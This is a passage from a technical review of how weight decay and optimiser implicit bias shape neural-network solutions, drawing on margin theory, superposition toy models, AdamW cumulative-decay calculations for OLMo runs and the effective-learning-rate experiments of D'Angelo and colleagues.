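The two studies are compatible. Gradient descent can find the secret positions without a regulariser. Weight decay becomes important when the network has first settled on a different solution, which can happen when it trains on a repeated dataset but not on fresh examples.

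### The largest margin for a given norm

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) calculated which solution a weak penalty favours. The margin on one example is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. A network's margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any example. Enlarging all the weights usually enlarges the margin, so a fair comparison requires networks with the same norm, as with circuit efficiency.

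They rely on an earlier theorem about what happens as λ shrinks towards zero. With a very weak penalty, the network can have large weights and therefore large margins. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example falls roughly exponentially as its margin grows, so the example with the smallest margin soon accounts for most of the remaining loss. For a given norm, the loss is then lowest when that smallest margin is as large as possible. In the limit, the solution that minimises loss plus penalty has the largest minimum margin for its norm.

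Morwani and colleagues studied modular addition in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that in every maximum-margin solution, each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues had already found the same kind of wave in a trained transformer.

Other solutions, such as a lookup table, fit the data just as well. The lookup table has two neurons for every pair of numbers, which together produce the right answer for that pair and cancel out for all others, so addition modulo 71 would need 10,082 neurons. Even with every neuron scaled as favourably as possible, the lookup table has only about a sixth of the margin that the cosine waves achieve with the same norm. The theorem assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table, so nothing is held out and both solutions are always right. The penalty therefore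 selects one of two equally accurate algorithms, which is a precise version of the weak claim.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed only partly matches the theorem. It used five frequencies for addition modulo 113, whereas under the theorem a maximum-margin network uses all 56. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the transformer has a different architecture and was trained on only part of the table. The network that Morwani and colleagues trained on addition modulo 71 did use all 35 available frequencies.

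Their result for sparse parity concerns neurons that raise their input to the power k. At the maximum margin, every active neuron gives zero weight to the irrelevant positions and equal weight to each of the k relevant ones. They checked this on (10, 4)-parity with 40 neurons, and the trained network approached the predicted margin after 30,000 steps. A preference for larger margins is enough to explain why the final network uses only the relevant positions, but it doesn't explain how the network finds them during training.

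The assumptions behind these results are demanding:

- The network has to reach the global minimum of the loss plus the penalty. The theorem doesn't cover a run that stops early or settles in a local minimum.
- The results describe the limit as λ goes to zero, and the time needed to get close to that limit is a separate matter.
- Multiplying all the weights by a constant must multiply every output by a fixed power of that constant. Language models with normalisation layers don't behave like this.
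- The penalty has to be a special norm that adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths in the case of addition, and not ordinary weight decay. With ordinary weight decay and ReLU neurons, each neuron put about 90% of its strength into one frequency instead of all of it.

Getting close took some effort even for tiny networks. Morwani and colleagues trained theirs on addition for 40,000 steps. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, a schedule nobody would use to train a language model.

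Networks can also reach a large margin without explicit weight decay. Morwani and colleagues note that others have proved that, in networks with the same scaling property, gradient descent without any penalty moves towards solutions that meet necessary conditions for the maximum margin, though these may not have the largest margin overall. This implicit bias applies only once the loss is low enough, so it too depends on the network having fitted its training data.

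### More features than dimensions

The competing solutions described so far all fit the training data. In superposition, a network has too few dimensions to represent every feature perfectly, so some error is unavoidable. A feature is a property of the input that is useful to represent, such as whether a passage is in French. A layer with m dimensions can represent at most m features at right angles to one another. If it represents more, some of their directions must overlap, and those features interfere with each other.

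In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n feature values, most of which are zero at any one time. A matrix W compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the network tries to recover the original list as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature has an importance Iᵢ, and training minimises the average of

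Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The formula does not penalise the weights. A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why superposition still appears. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

The network could use the whole dimension for the first feature, with W = (1, 0). It then recovers that feature perfectly but can only output a constant for the second. The best constant is p, which gives an average loss of p(1 − p).

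The network could instead represent both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, the hidden value is 1 and the network correctly outputs (1, 0). If only the second is active, the hidden value is −1 and the network correctly outputs (0, 1). If both are active, they cancel, and the network outputs (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), with a loss of 2. Both are active with probability p², so the average loss is 2p².

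Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when 2p² is less than p(1 − p), that is, when p is below one third. If each feature is active 10% of the time, sharing reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.02. If each is active half the time, sharing doubles it from 0.25 to 0.5. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing reduces the loss only when p is below about 8%. The preference for superposition comes entirely from the loss, the shortage of dimensions and the rarity of the features.

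Weight decay works against sharing. The shared solution has a squared norm of 2 and the unshared one has a squared norm of 1, so sharing adds λ/2 to the penalty. With p at 10%, sharing lowers the loss by 0.07, which outweighs the added penalty for any λ below 0.14. With p at 0.1%, it lowers the loss by just under 0.001, so dropping the second feature gives a lower total when λ is above about 0.002. This is a small example of the strong claim, in which the penalty makes a network end up with a higher training loss. The network drops the rare feature because representing it lowers the average loss so little.

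The same arithmetic applies with more features. If each represented feature has a direction of length 1, the squared norm of W equals the number of represented features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how Elhage and colleagues used this count to work out how many dimensions each feature gets. Weight decay on W therefore adds roughly the same penalty for each feature the network represents.

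Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks, but they are much less certain that real networks share the geometric patterns found in their toy model or the way those patterns develop during training.

### Storing examples instead of features

The original toy model was trained on unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model on limited datasets. With a small dataset, the model stored individual training examples in superposition, and with a large one it stored the features. In between, it showed double descent, where test performance gets worse and then better again. The follow-up post *More findings on memorization and double descent* reports replicating some of the results.

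Individual training examples are ideal for superposition because no input contains two of them. In the two-feature case, errors came only from inputs where both features were active, so these errors don't arise with individual examples. In the forum discussion of the paper, one of the researchers calls a single example the sparsest possible feature. He adds that with repeated data, a network can store examples and general features at the same time.

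This resembles the competition between memorising and generalising in modular addition, and a weight penalty could influence it in the same way. But Anthropic's summary of the work describes two regimes that depend on dataset size, which doesn't by itself show that a regulariser determined the outcome.

### Using weight decay as a control

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how much superposition a toy model has. Their models had 1,000 or 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. In most experiments, some features were much more common than others. Every training step used fresh data. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than one half.

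With ordinary weight decay, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions and left out the rarest. To get strong superposition, where the model represents nearly all the features, Liu and colleagues used what they call negative weight decay. It pulls the length of every feature's direction towards 1, which prevents the model from dropping any feature.

The experiment shows that a regulariser can control superposition, in the direction that the two-feature case predicts. It gives less evidence about what happens without one, because the ten strengths Liu and colleagues tried in their systematic comparison were evenly spaced from −1 to 1, which leaves out zero. The strong superposition in their main results therefore comes from an extra force that ordinary language-model training doesn't include.

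The amount of superposition changed how the loss depended on the number of dimensions, m. When superposition was weak, the loss came from the features that the model ignored and depended on how common they were. When it was strong, the loss came from overlaps between feature directions. The average squared overlap between directions spread out in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the dimensions should roughly halve the loss. As long as the features weren't too unequal, the loss in the larger toy models scaled as m to a power between −0.89 and −1.01, depending on the distribution of features.

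### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They did not train any of these models or vary the weight decay. They used tokens as a stand-in for features. Each token has its own row of weights in the model's output layer.

Some of the comparison is measured directly. They calculated how much the rows overlap in each published model and found that the average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/m. They also measured every model's loss on four text collections and counted how often each token occurs.

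The overlaps are weaker evidence than they may seem. A model can't fit 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions without overlap unless it gives most of them no direction, and random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement shows that the output layer is crowded and that its directions are reasonably well spread out, as in the toy model with strong superposition, but it doesn't show what caused this.

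The link between overlap and loss is inferred from a fitted curve. Liu and colleagues assumed that each model's loss is the sum of a part that shrinks as a power of the model's width, m, and a part that doesn't depend on size. They let the second part differ between model families and text collections. The best fit had an exponent of 0.91, close to the toy model's value of 1. For Chinchilla, a family of models from another laboratory, they derived an exponent of 0.88 by combining a published scaling law with the relation between width and total size.

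An exponent near 1 doesn't show that overlap causes the loss, because wider language models usually have more layers too, so the fit mixes the benefits of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the losses from limited width and limited depth are probably similar in size and shrink at a similar rate. That may be right, but they didn't measure the two separately.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that weight decay suppresses superposition in language models and that training methods which encourage superposition could do better. Both suggestions extrapolate from the toy model. They acknowledge that language models don't need negative weight decay to reach strong superposition, and that they didn't study why.

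One explanation they offer is the loss function. In the toy model, ignoring a rare feature raises the loss only when that feature appears. In a language model, a token whose output weights are all zero gets a logit of zero even in contexts where the token makes no sense. To lower its probability in those contexts, the model has to give the token an output direction that points away from the model's representations of them. The training objective would then favour representing even the rarest tokens, and weight decay would counteract this.

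## How much weight decay and implicit bias can do in the length of a run

Language-model developers usually set the weight-decay coefficient λ to about 0.1, a tenth of the value that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition. That ratio is a poor guide to the decay's total effect over a run, because decay acts at every step and a pretraining run can have far more steps than theirs did.

AdamW changes a weight θ at step t by the rule

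θₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ₋₁ − ηuₜ

Here η is the learning rate and uₜ is the normalised update. AdamW computes uₜ by dividing a running average of the weight's recent gradients by their typical size plus a tiny constant ε, which prevents division by zero. This division keeps uₜ mostly between −1 and 1, whether the gradients are large or small.

If a weight receives no gradient, uₜ is zero, and each step just multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. For small ηλ this factor is almost exactly e to the power −ηλ. Multiplying the factors for all the steps adds up their exponents, so after T steps

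θ_T = θ₀ × exp(−Σηλ)

The sum in the exponent is the cumulative decay. In the modular addition run, it reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, by which point an unused weight has shrunk to 37% of its starting value.

### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, point out that under the same rule, the current weight is a moving average of past updates, each scaled by 1/λ, in which older updates count for less. An update's influence shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps, which they call the timescale. The cumulative decay is therefore the number of timescales in the run. This description is limited because each update also depends on the weights at the time.

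Wang and Aitchison also prove that if a network's outputs don't change when all its weights are scaled by the same factor, then doubling λ and ε while halving the learning rate η and the starting weights leaves its outputs exactly the same at every step. Language models with normalisation layers only partly have this property, but the result is still a good reason to compare runs by ηλ rather than λ.

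The timescale that gave the best performance was a roughly constant number of epochs, both for image classifiers trained on 80,000 to 1.28 million pictures and for a language model with 124 million parameters trained for about four epochs. The best λ therefore fell as the dataset grew.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models on 20 to 1,280 training tokens per model parameter. The best timescale, as a fraction of the run, was roughly proportional to one over the square root of tokens per parameter, so the best cumulative decay was larger for runs with more tokens per parameter. A constant timescale in epochs would instead give every run the same cumulative decay, because pretraining normally lasts one epoch. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak, the best cumulative decay would have been about 4.5 at 20 tokens per parameter and somewhat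 over 30 at 1,000. The actual totals are about half as large because the learning rate rose briefly and then fell to zero.

The two findings may not conflict much. The language-model datasets that Wang and Aitchison compared differed in size by only a factor of four. Over that range, the square-root rule changes the best timescale by a factor of two, which was also the spacing between the values of λ they tried.

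Bergsma and colleagues chose the weight decay coefficient λ to minimise loss on held-out text, and the gains from tuning it were small. Still, a developer who follows their rule uses enough decay to remove most of any weight that the gradient doesn't maintain.

### Cumulative decay in published runs

Developers of open models publish enough settings to calculate the cumulative decay. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) lists those for OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each step uses 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the planned 2 trillion tokens take about 477,000 steps. The learning rate follows a cosine curve from 0.0004 down to 0.00004, which averages 0.00022 if the short warm-up is ignored. With λ = 0.1, the cumulative decay is about 10. The paper's experiments use the same schedule but stop after 200 billion tokens, when the cumulative decay is about 1.9.

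*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model in the series with 32 billion parameters. If λ was again 0.1 and each sequence had 8,192 tokens, the total over its full pretraining schedule would be about 23. Its developers cut the schedule short, so the real total is lower. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for eight passes over a billion tokens.

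The post-training recipe in *OLMo* (2024) uses three epochs of supervised fine-tuning with no weight decay (λ = 0). The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also uses no weight decay. The values in the table's reinforcement learning row are illustrative and don't describe a particular model.

| Run | Learning rate | λ | Steps | Cumulative decay | Share left of a weight with no gradient |
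|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.001 | 1 | 40,000 | 40 | practically none |
| OLMo-1B, full schedule (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*) | 0.0004 to 0.00004 | 0.1 | 477,000 | 10 | 0.003% |
| Same schedule, stopped at 200 billion tokens | about 0.0004 | 0.1 | 48,000 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B (*Olmo 3*) | 0.0006 to 0.00006 | 0.1 (assumed) | up to 707,000 | up to 23 | practically none |
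| Eight passes over a billion tokens (*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*) | 0.002 at peak | 0.3 | 3,800 | up to 2.3 | 10% or more |
| OLMo supervised fine-tuning (*OLMo*) | 0.000002 at peak | 0 | three epochs | 0 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning (illustrative) | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 99.98% |

The modular addition network generalised after about 10,000 steps, when its cumulative decay was about 10. OLMo-1B reaches the same total by the end of pretraining with a λ one tenth as large, so a small λ doesn't make weight decay negligible in a long run. The run with λ = 0.3 accumulates less than a quarter as much decay as OLMo-1B, so a large λ doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Researchers sometimes use even larger values when they repeat data, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a best λ of up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters.

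These totals apply only to weights that decay. Olmo 3 was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, which hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, so their cumulative decay is zero however long the run lasts.

Weight decay has almost no effect in short post-training runs. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* sets λ to 0.0000001 for fine-tuning, and even at the paper's highest learning rate, the learning rate times λ would take 100 billion steps to add up to 1. In the reinforcement learning example, decay would reduce a weight of 0.02 by 0.000004 over the whole run, while a steady gradient could move it by up to about 0.002, which is 500 times as far. Weight decay during such a run can't explain why the model acquired or kept a behaviour, although weight decay in pretraining may have influenced the starting model.

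The companies behind the most capable closed models don't publish these settings, so anyone who explains such a model's behaviour by weight decay has to guess the cumulative decay.

### Why AdamW doesn't minimise the penalised loss

Cumulative decay describes how weights shrink when they receive no gradients. Most weights in a trained network do receive gradients, so their size depends on where the gradient and weight decay terms of the update balance.

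When an optimiser minimises the training loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², a weight settles where the size of the training loss gradient equals λ|θ|. With AdamW, it settles where the size of the average *normalised* update equals λ|θ|. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves this for runs that use all the data at every step and converge. *DepthBench* (2026) uses starting weights with a typical size of 0.02 and λ = 0.1. A weight of that size is in balance when its average normalised update is 0.002, far below the maximum of about 1.

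Rescaling the loss shows that the two balances are different. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the penalty relatively weaker and moves the penalised solution. AdamW divides out the factor of 100, so it follows the same path apart from the small effect of ε.

The size of the penalty also suggests that training does not minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty. A billion weights of 0.02 have a squared norm of 400,000, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty, λ/2 times the squared norm, would be 20,000 nats. The 610-million-parameter models that Bergsma and colleagues trained had losses of around 2.6 nats. An optimiser that minimised the sum would give up nearly everything the model had learned to shrink its weights.

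A more realistic estimate accounts for noise. Each pretraining step uses a small sample of the data, so a weight's gradient varies a lot from step to step. If the gradient's typical size is s, the average normalised update is roughly the average gradient divided by s, and weight decay balances it much as a penalty of strength λs would, rather than one of strength λ. OLMo-1B's developers cap the overall length of the gradient at 1. Across a billion weights, this limits the typical s to about 0.00003, so the effective strength is around 0.000003.

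If λ = 0.1 were the true strength of the penalty, a reduction of 0.002 in squared norm would offset a behaviour that raises the loss by 1 nat on one example in 10,000. At the effective strength, the reduction has to be about 60, which is the combined squared norm of some 160,000 weights of 0.02. This estimate is rough, because s differs between weights and changes during training. It doesn't rule out the strong claim in pretraining, but the behaviour would have to come with a much larger reduction in squared norm than the textbook formula implies.

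### A weak but steady gradient

Suppose a circuit reduces the loss only slightly, so that one of its weights receives a gradient of 0.000001, always in the same direction. Under a true penalty with λ = 0.1, this gradient could maintain a weight of at most 0.00001, and the circuit would practically disappear. AdamW divides the gradient by the gradient's typical size, which is also 0.000001. If ε is much smaller than that, the normalised update is close to 1, and the weight could in principle grow to 10. OLMo-1B uses an unusually large ε of 0.00001, which lowers the limit to about 0.9, still far above the usual size of a weight.

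Under AdamW, a circuit is vulnerable to weight decay when its gradient is inconsistent, because normalised updates largely cancel if their direction keeps changing. With λ = 0.1, a weight stays at 0.02 only if the steady part of its gradient is at least 1/500 of the gradient's typical size. A circuit for a rare situation may fall short of this if it shares its weights with circuits that the model uses constantly, because their gradients add noise. So a behaviour's small contribution to the loss isn't enough to show that weight decay should have removed it.

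Without noise, the average normalised update can't exceed about 1, so no weight can settle above 1/λ. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges while using all the data at every step, it ends at a point that satisfies the usual conditions for minimising the loss under this cap. The cap doesn't penalise large weights that stay below it. With λ = 0.1, the cap is 10, which is 500 times the typical starting weight in *DepthBench*.

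Xie and Li checked the cap by training a two-layer transformer on a small text dataset for 12,800 epochs. With λ at 1 and 2, the largest weight approached 1 and 0.5 as predicted, as long as the two running averages in AdamW had suitable settings. Using half the data at each step gave similar results. They think a run with a lot of gradient noise is unlikely to reach the cap.

The modular addition run also used AdamW with all the data at every step, so the theorem seems to count against explaining grokking by squared norm. That explanation may still hold, because Xie and Li leave the constant ε out of the theorem. With ε included, a noise-free weight well below the cap settles where its gradient has size λε|θ|, as it would under a squared-norm penalty of strength λε. At λ = 1 and the common default for ε, that strength is 0.00000001. A penalty this small can only matter between solutions that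 have almost the same training loss, but the weak claim requires no more than that. The networks had also fitted their training data, so very little of the loss was left to outweigh the penalty.

### Large margins without a penalty

Where weight decay is absent or too weak, the optimiser may still favour some solutions over others, which is called implicit bias. The standard theorem on it is in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). The theorem concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies the features of each input by a list of weights w, adds the results, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the sum. The data must be separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly.

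Once the classifier gets everything right, it can always lower the loss further by enlarging its weights, so they grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps of ordinary gradient descent

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the solution with the largest margin for its Euclidean norm (the square root of the squared norm) and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. As log t grows, the first term dominates, and the classifier ends up pointing in the direction of ŵ. A vanishing weight penalty selects the same solution, and for the same reason: the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. Neither the starting weights nor the learning rate affects the limit, as long as the learning rate is small enough.

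The direction converges extremely slowly, with its error shrinking as 1/log t while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 but the error only halves. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, so a run of 477,000 steps would have to continue to about 230 billion steps to halve its error. In a run of 2,000 steps, the last 1,800 reduce the error by only about 30%.

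Soudry and colleagues illustrate the late stage with an image classifier trained without weight decay. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but its error rate on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The theorem doesn't cover the full training of such a network, though these results are consistent with it.

### What changes with Adam

Gradient descent on separable data maximises the Euclidean margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay, instead maximises the max-norm margin, the margin relative to the largest single weight. Their proof assumes that Adam uses all the data at every step and that ε is zero.

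A dataset with a single example shows the difference. If the example has features 2 and 1 and a positive label, its margin is 2w₁ + w₂. For a fixed Euclidean norm, the margin is largest when w₁ is twice w₂. For a fixed largest weight, it is largest when the weights are equal, because the smaller weight can increase without raising the largest. Adam therefore relies more on the weaker feature than gradient descent does. Neither solution is simpler in any obvious sense, so anyone who appeals to "the bias towards simple solutions" has to specify the optimiser.

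Adam's margin can also converge faster than gradient descent's. If the learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove on the error in Adam's margin shrinks by a factor of 5.6 between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. The logarithmic rate for gradient descent gives a factor of 2 over the same steps.

Earlier work had shown that with a positive ε, Adam eventually favours the Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile the two results. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam approaches the max-norm solution. Once they are much smaller, its updates resemble those of gradient descent, and the classifier slowly turns towards the Euclidean solution. For most of the learning-rate schedules they study, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after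 a time that grows as a power of log(1/ε). Moving a fixed distance towards the Euclidean solution, however, takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million at the usual setting. The late change can improve or worsen performance on new examples, so it can resemble grokking or its reverse.

Adam's implicit bias also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can lose its bias toward the max-norm margin when it uses one example at a time, and proves that on one family of datasets it reaches the Euclidean max-margin solution instead. A language model's batch contains many examples but only a tiny part of the dataset, so neither the full-batch nor the single-example result clearly applies.

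### Text is not separable in practice

All these margin theorems describe what happens after a model has fitted its data. Suppose that the words "she opened the" appear many times in a model's training text, followed by "door" 60% of the time and "window" 40% of the time. The lowest loss comes from predicting those probabilities, which requires the logit of "door" to be about 0.4 higher than that of "window". Enlarging the weights beyond this point raises the loss. The best solution, with an average loss of about 0.67 nats, is therefore finite. The weights don't grow endlessly, so the mechanism that favours large margins doesn't start.

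Long passages of text are almost all unique, so a large enough model may in principle be able to memorise every continuation and make the data separable. But gradient descent may need an exponentially small loss to get close to the maximum margin, and pretraining stops long before that. Bergsma and colleagues report a best loss of 2.56 nats for their 610-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 8%. The model in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* still had a loss of 3.12 after eight passes over the same billion tokens.

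The AdamW theorem from Xie and Li doesn't assume separable data, but it does assume noise-free gradients and weights that converge. Pretraining has noisy gradients, and its learning rate usually falls on a schedule that ends after a planned number of tokens, whether or not the weights have converged.

Pretraining may still have an implicit bias. In sparse parity, the gradient pointed towards the secret positions from the first step, so the bias didn't depend on a close fit. The margin theorems don't describe that kind of bias, and they give no estimate of its strength in a language model.

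Supervised fine-tuning comes closer to the assumptions of the implicit-bias theorems when it repeats a small set of demonstrations until the model predicts them almost perfectly. Even then, the theorem for gradient descent makes the starting weights irrelevant only in the limit of infinitely many steps. A fine-tuning run starts from the pretrained weights and lasts perhaps a few thousand steps, so the term that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps has hardly any time to outweigh them.

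## What weight decay changes in language-model pretraining

Weight decay has time to act in a long pretraining run, but it may not have the same effect as in the modular addition network. Language models have normalisation layers, which that network lacks, and a smaller norm doesn't mean a simpler function for weights that feed directly into these layers.

### Weights that only have a direction

Doubling the weights just before a normalisation layer does not change that layer's output. These weights are called scale-invariant because the network's output depends on their direction (their sizes relative to one another) but not on their norm.

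A norm penalty can't favour one function over another when the two solutions differ only in scale-invariant weights, because shrinking those weights in either solution lowers its penalty without changing its loss. The weak and strong claims both compare the norms that two solutions require, but neither solution requires a particular norm for these weights.

Weight decay still affects training, because the norm of the weights determines how far each update turns them. An update of length 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector of length 10 turns it by about 0.6 degrees. If decay has shrunk the vector to length 5, the same update turns it by about 1.1 degrees. The effective learning rate is the size of an update relative to the weights it changes. With Adam it is roughly η/‖w‖, where η is the learning rate, but with plain gradient descent it is η/‖w‖², because the gradient of a scale-invariant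 layer also shrinks as the weights grow.

Moving scale-invariant weights along their current direction doesn't change the loss, so updates are roughly at right angles to the weights, and each one makes them slightly longer. Without decay the weights keep growing, and a fixed learning rate turns them less and less. With decay, growth and shrinkage balance when

‖w‖² = η‖u‖² / 2λ

where u is the normalised update. Each step then turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηλ). This assumes that successive updates are unrelated, which isn't quite true of an optimiser with momentum. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the angle is 0.6 degrees for λ = 0.1 and 1.1 degrees for λ = 0.3. For scale-invariant weights, tripling the decay means faster turning and nothing else.

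How much of a transformer this covers depends on its design. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total called the residual stream, and most designs normalise the stream before the next layer uses it. Attention layers compare queries with keys to set how much each earlier position contributes, then combine the values from those positions. Feed-forward layers process each position separately.

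| Weights doubled | Effect |
|---|---|
| Query or key weights, with query-key normalisation | None |
| Query or key weights, without it | Attention scores double, so attention becomes more selective |
| Value or attention-output weights | The attention layer contributes twice as much to the stream |
| Feed-forward weights | The feed-forward layer contributes more to the stream |
| Final output weights | All logits double, so predictions become more confident |
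| All weights that add to the stream, doubled together | None |

The models in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) have query-key normalisation, but GPT-2 and Llama 2 don't, so none of the large matrices in those two models is scale-invariant on its own. D’Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that transformers aren't scale-invariant, but they found that the gradients in GPT-2 were larger when the weight norm was smaller, as they would be in a scale-invariant network. The effective learning rate may therefore be useful even for networks that aren't scale-invariant.

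### The same loss curve without decay

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, which they trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They ran 50,000 steps of AdamW, each on 256 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of 3.3 billion tokens, or about 26 per parameter. The learning rate peaked at 0.0006 and then fell tenfold, so the cumulative decay was roughly 1.7 at λ = 0.1 and 5 at λ = 0.3.

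The traditional reason for using weight decay, to prevent overfitting, didn't apply. The generalisation gap (the difference between loss on held-out text and loss on training text) stayed close to zero throughout training, even without weight decay. The same was true of a model with 774 million parameters.

GPT-2 runs with weight decay of λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 both finished with a lower training loss than the run without decay. They had a higher training loss for much of the run and overtook it only as the learning rate fell. The team that trained Chinchilla had already seen an improvement of about 0.02 from weight decay, mostly late in training.

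To explain the late improvement, D’Angelo and colleagues borrow a result about fitting a straight-line model by gradient descent with noisy gradients. After t steps, the remaining error is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

Here w₀ is the starting point, w* is the best solution, μ measures how sharply the loss curves, and σ² measures the noise. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster, so the effect of the starting point fades sooner, but it also enlarges the noise term. On this account, weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high, and the noise hides the progress until the learning rate falls and the loss drops. When the researchers continued training from intermediate points with a tiny learning rate, they found that a model with a higher loss could indeed be at the better point.

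Their most informative experiment removed weight decay but kept the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. They recorded this ratio throughout the runs with λ = 0.1 and 0.3, then trained models without decay, adjusting the learning rate at each step to reproduce it. The loss curves matched those of the original runs from start to finish. If weight decay had lowered the loss by making the model simpler, changing the learning rate should not have reproduced its effect so completely.

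The match held only with numbers stored in float32. In bfloat16, a more compact format commonly used for language models, the runs without decay diverged partway through: the loss shot up and didn't recover. Bfloat16 is less precise, with 7 binary digits for the fractional part of a number against 23 in float32. In a further experiment with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 prevented this but slowed learning, while adding weight decay allowed the higher rate. Numerical stability is thus a good practical reason to use weight decay, and it doesn't depend on which behaviours are simple.

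D’Angelo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their closing section they write "seldom valuable" instead. The second wording fits the evidence better, because they acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments, and they report most of their language-model results without error bars.

Experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues on image classifiers, which trained on the same pictures many times, also weaken the penalty explanation. Networks trained with different learning rates ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their error rates on new pictures differed. The penalised loss can't explain that difference. The researchers attribute it to noise, which weight decay and a large learning rate together sustain.

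The language-model results count against two versions of a regularisation explanation. Weight decay can't help by preventing overfitting if the model isn't overfitting. Decay of ordinary strength also lowered the average training loss, whereas the strong claim requires a penalty that raises it. The average could still hide a rare behaviour that became worse. More importantly, the weak claim is about which solution training reaches among those with equal loss, and comparing loss curves can't show that.

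### Equal loss with different internals

Two models can make equally good predictions and still compute them differently. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. (They are a different group from Liu, Liu and Gore, who studied superposition.) Liu, Xie and colleagues wrote the rules that generated the text, so they knew the true probability of every word and the lowest loss any model could reach. Their models learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

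On text from an artificial grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A transformer with 235 million parameters reached 3.204 with ordinary training. The researchers trained another with an added objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks, and it reached 3.206. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover facts about the grammar from each model's internal activations. On one task, the classifier got 49.2% right with the normally trained model and 42.3% with the other. It got 39.7% with a simulated lookup table, which had the lowest possible loss and whose internal state was just the list of correct probabilities.

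Even without sabotage, accuracy on such tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models beat smaller ones at the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on the three kinds of artificial text.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to an implicit bias towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measured the sabotaged model as more than twice as sharp as the normal one. They also prove that the noise in stochastic gradient descent slowly moves a network along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones. Text stays partly unpredictable even for a perfect model, so this noise never disappears. The bias can therefore work in language modelling without the near-zero loss that the margin theorems need.

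The effect still needs a lot of training, because the proof starts from a model that already has the lowest possible loss and covers a number of steps that grows as one over the square of the learning rate. Liu and colleagues say that reaching such a state on real text is too expensive at present. Their work shows that something other than the loss can determine which solution training reaches, but they didn't vary weight decay, so whether decay can do this remains open.

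### Low-rank attention

Weight decay can directly change the function a model computes through its attention layers. In a standard attention layer, the query and key weights affect the attention scores only through their product, and the value and output weights affect the layer's output only through theirs. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that a squared-norm penalty on two such matrices acts as a different penalty on their product.

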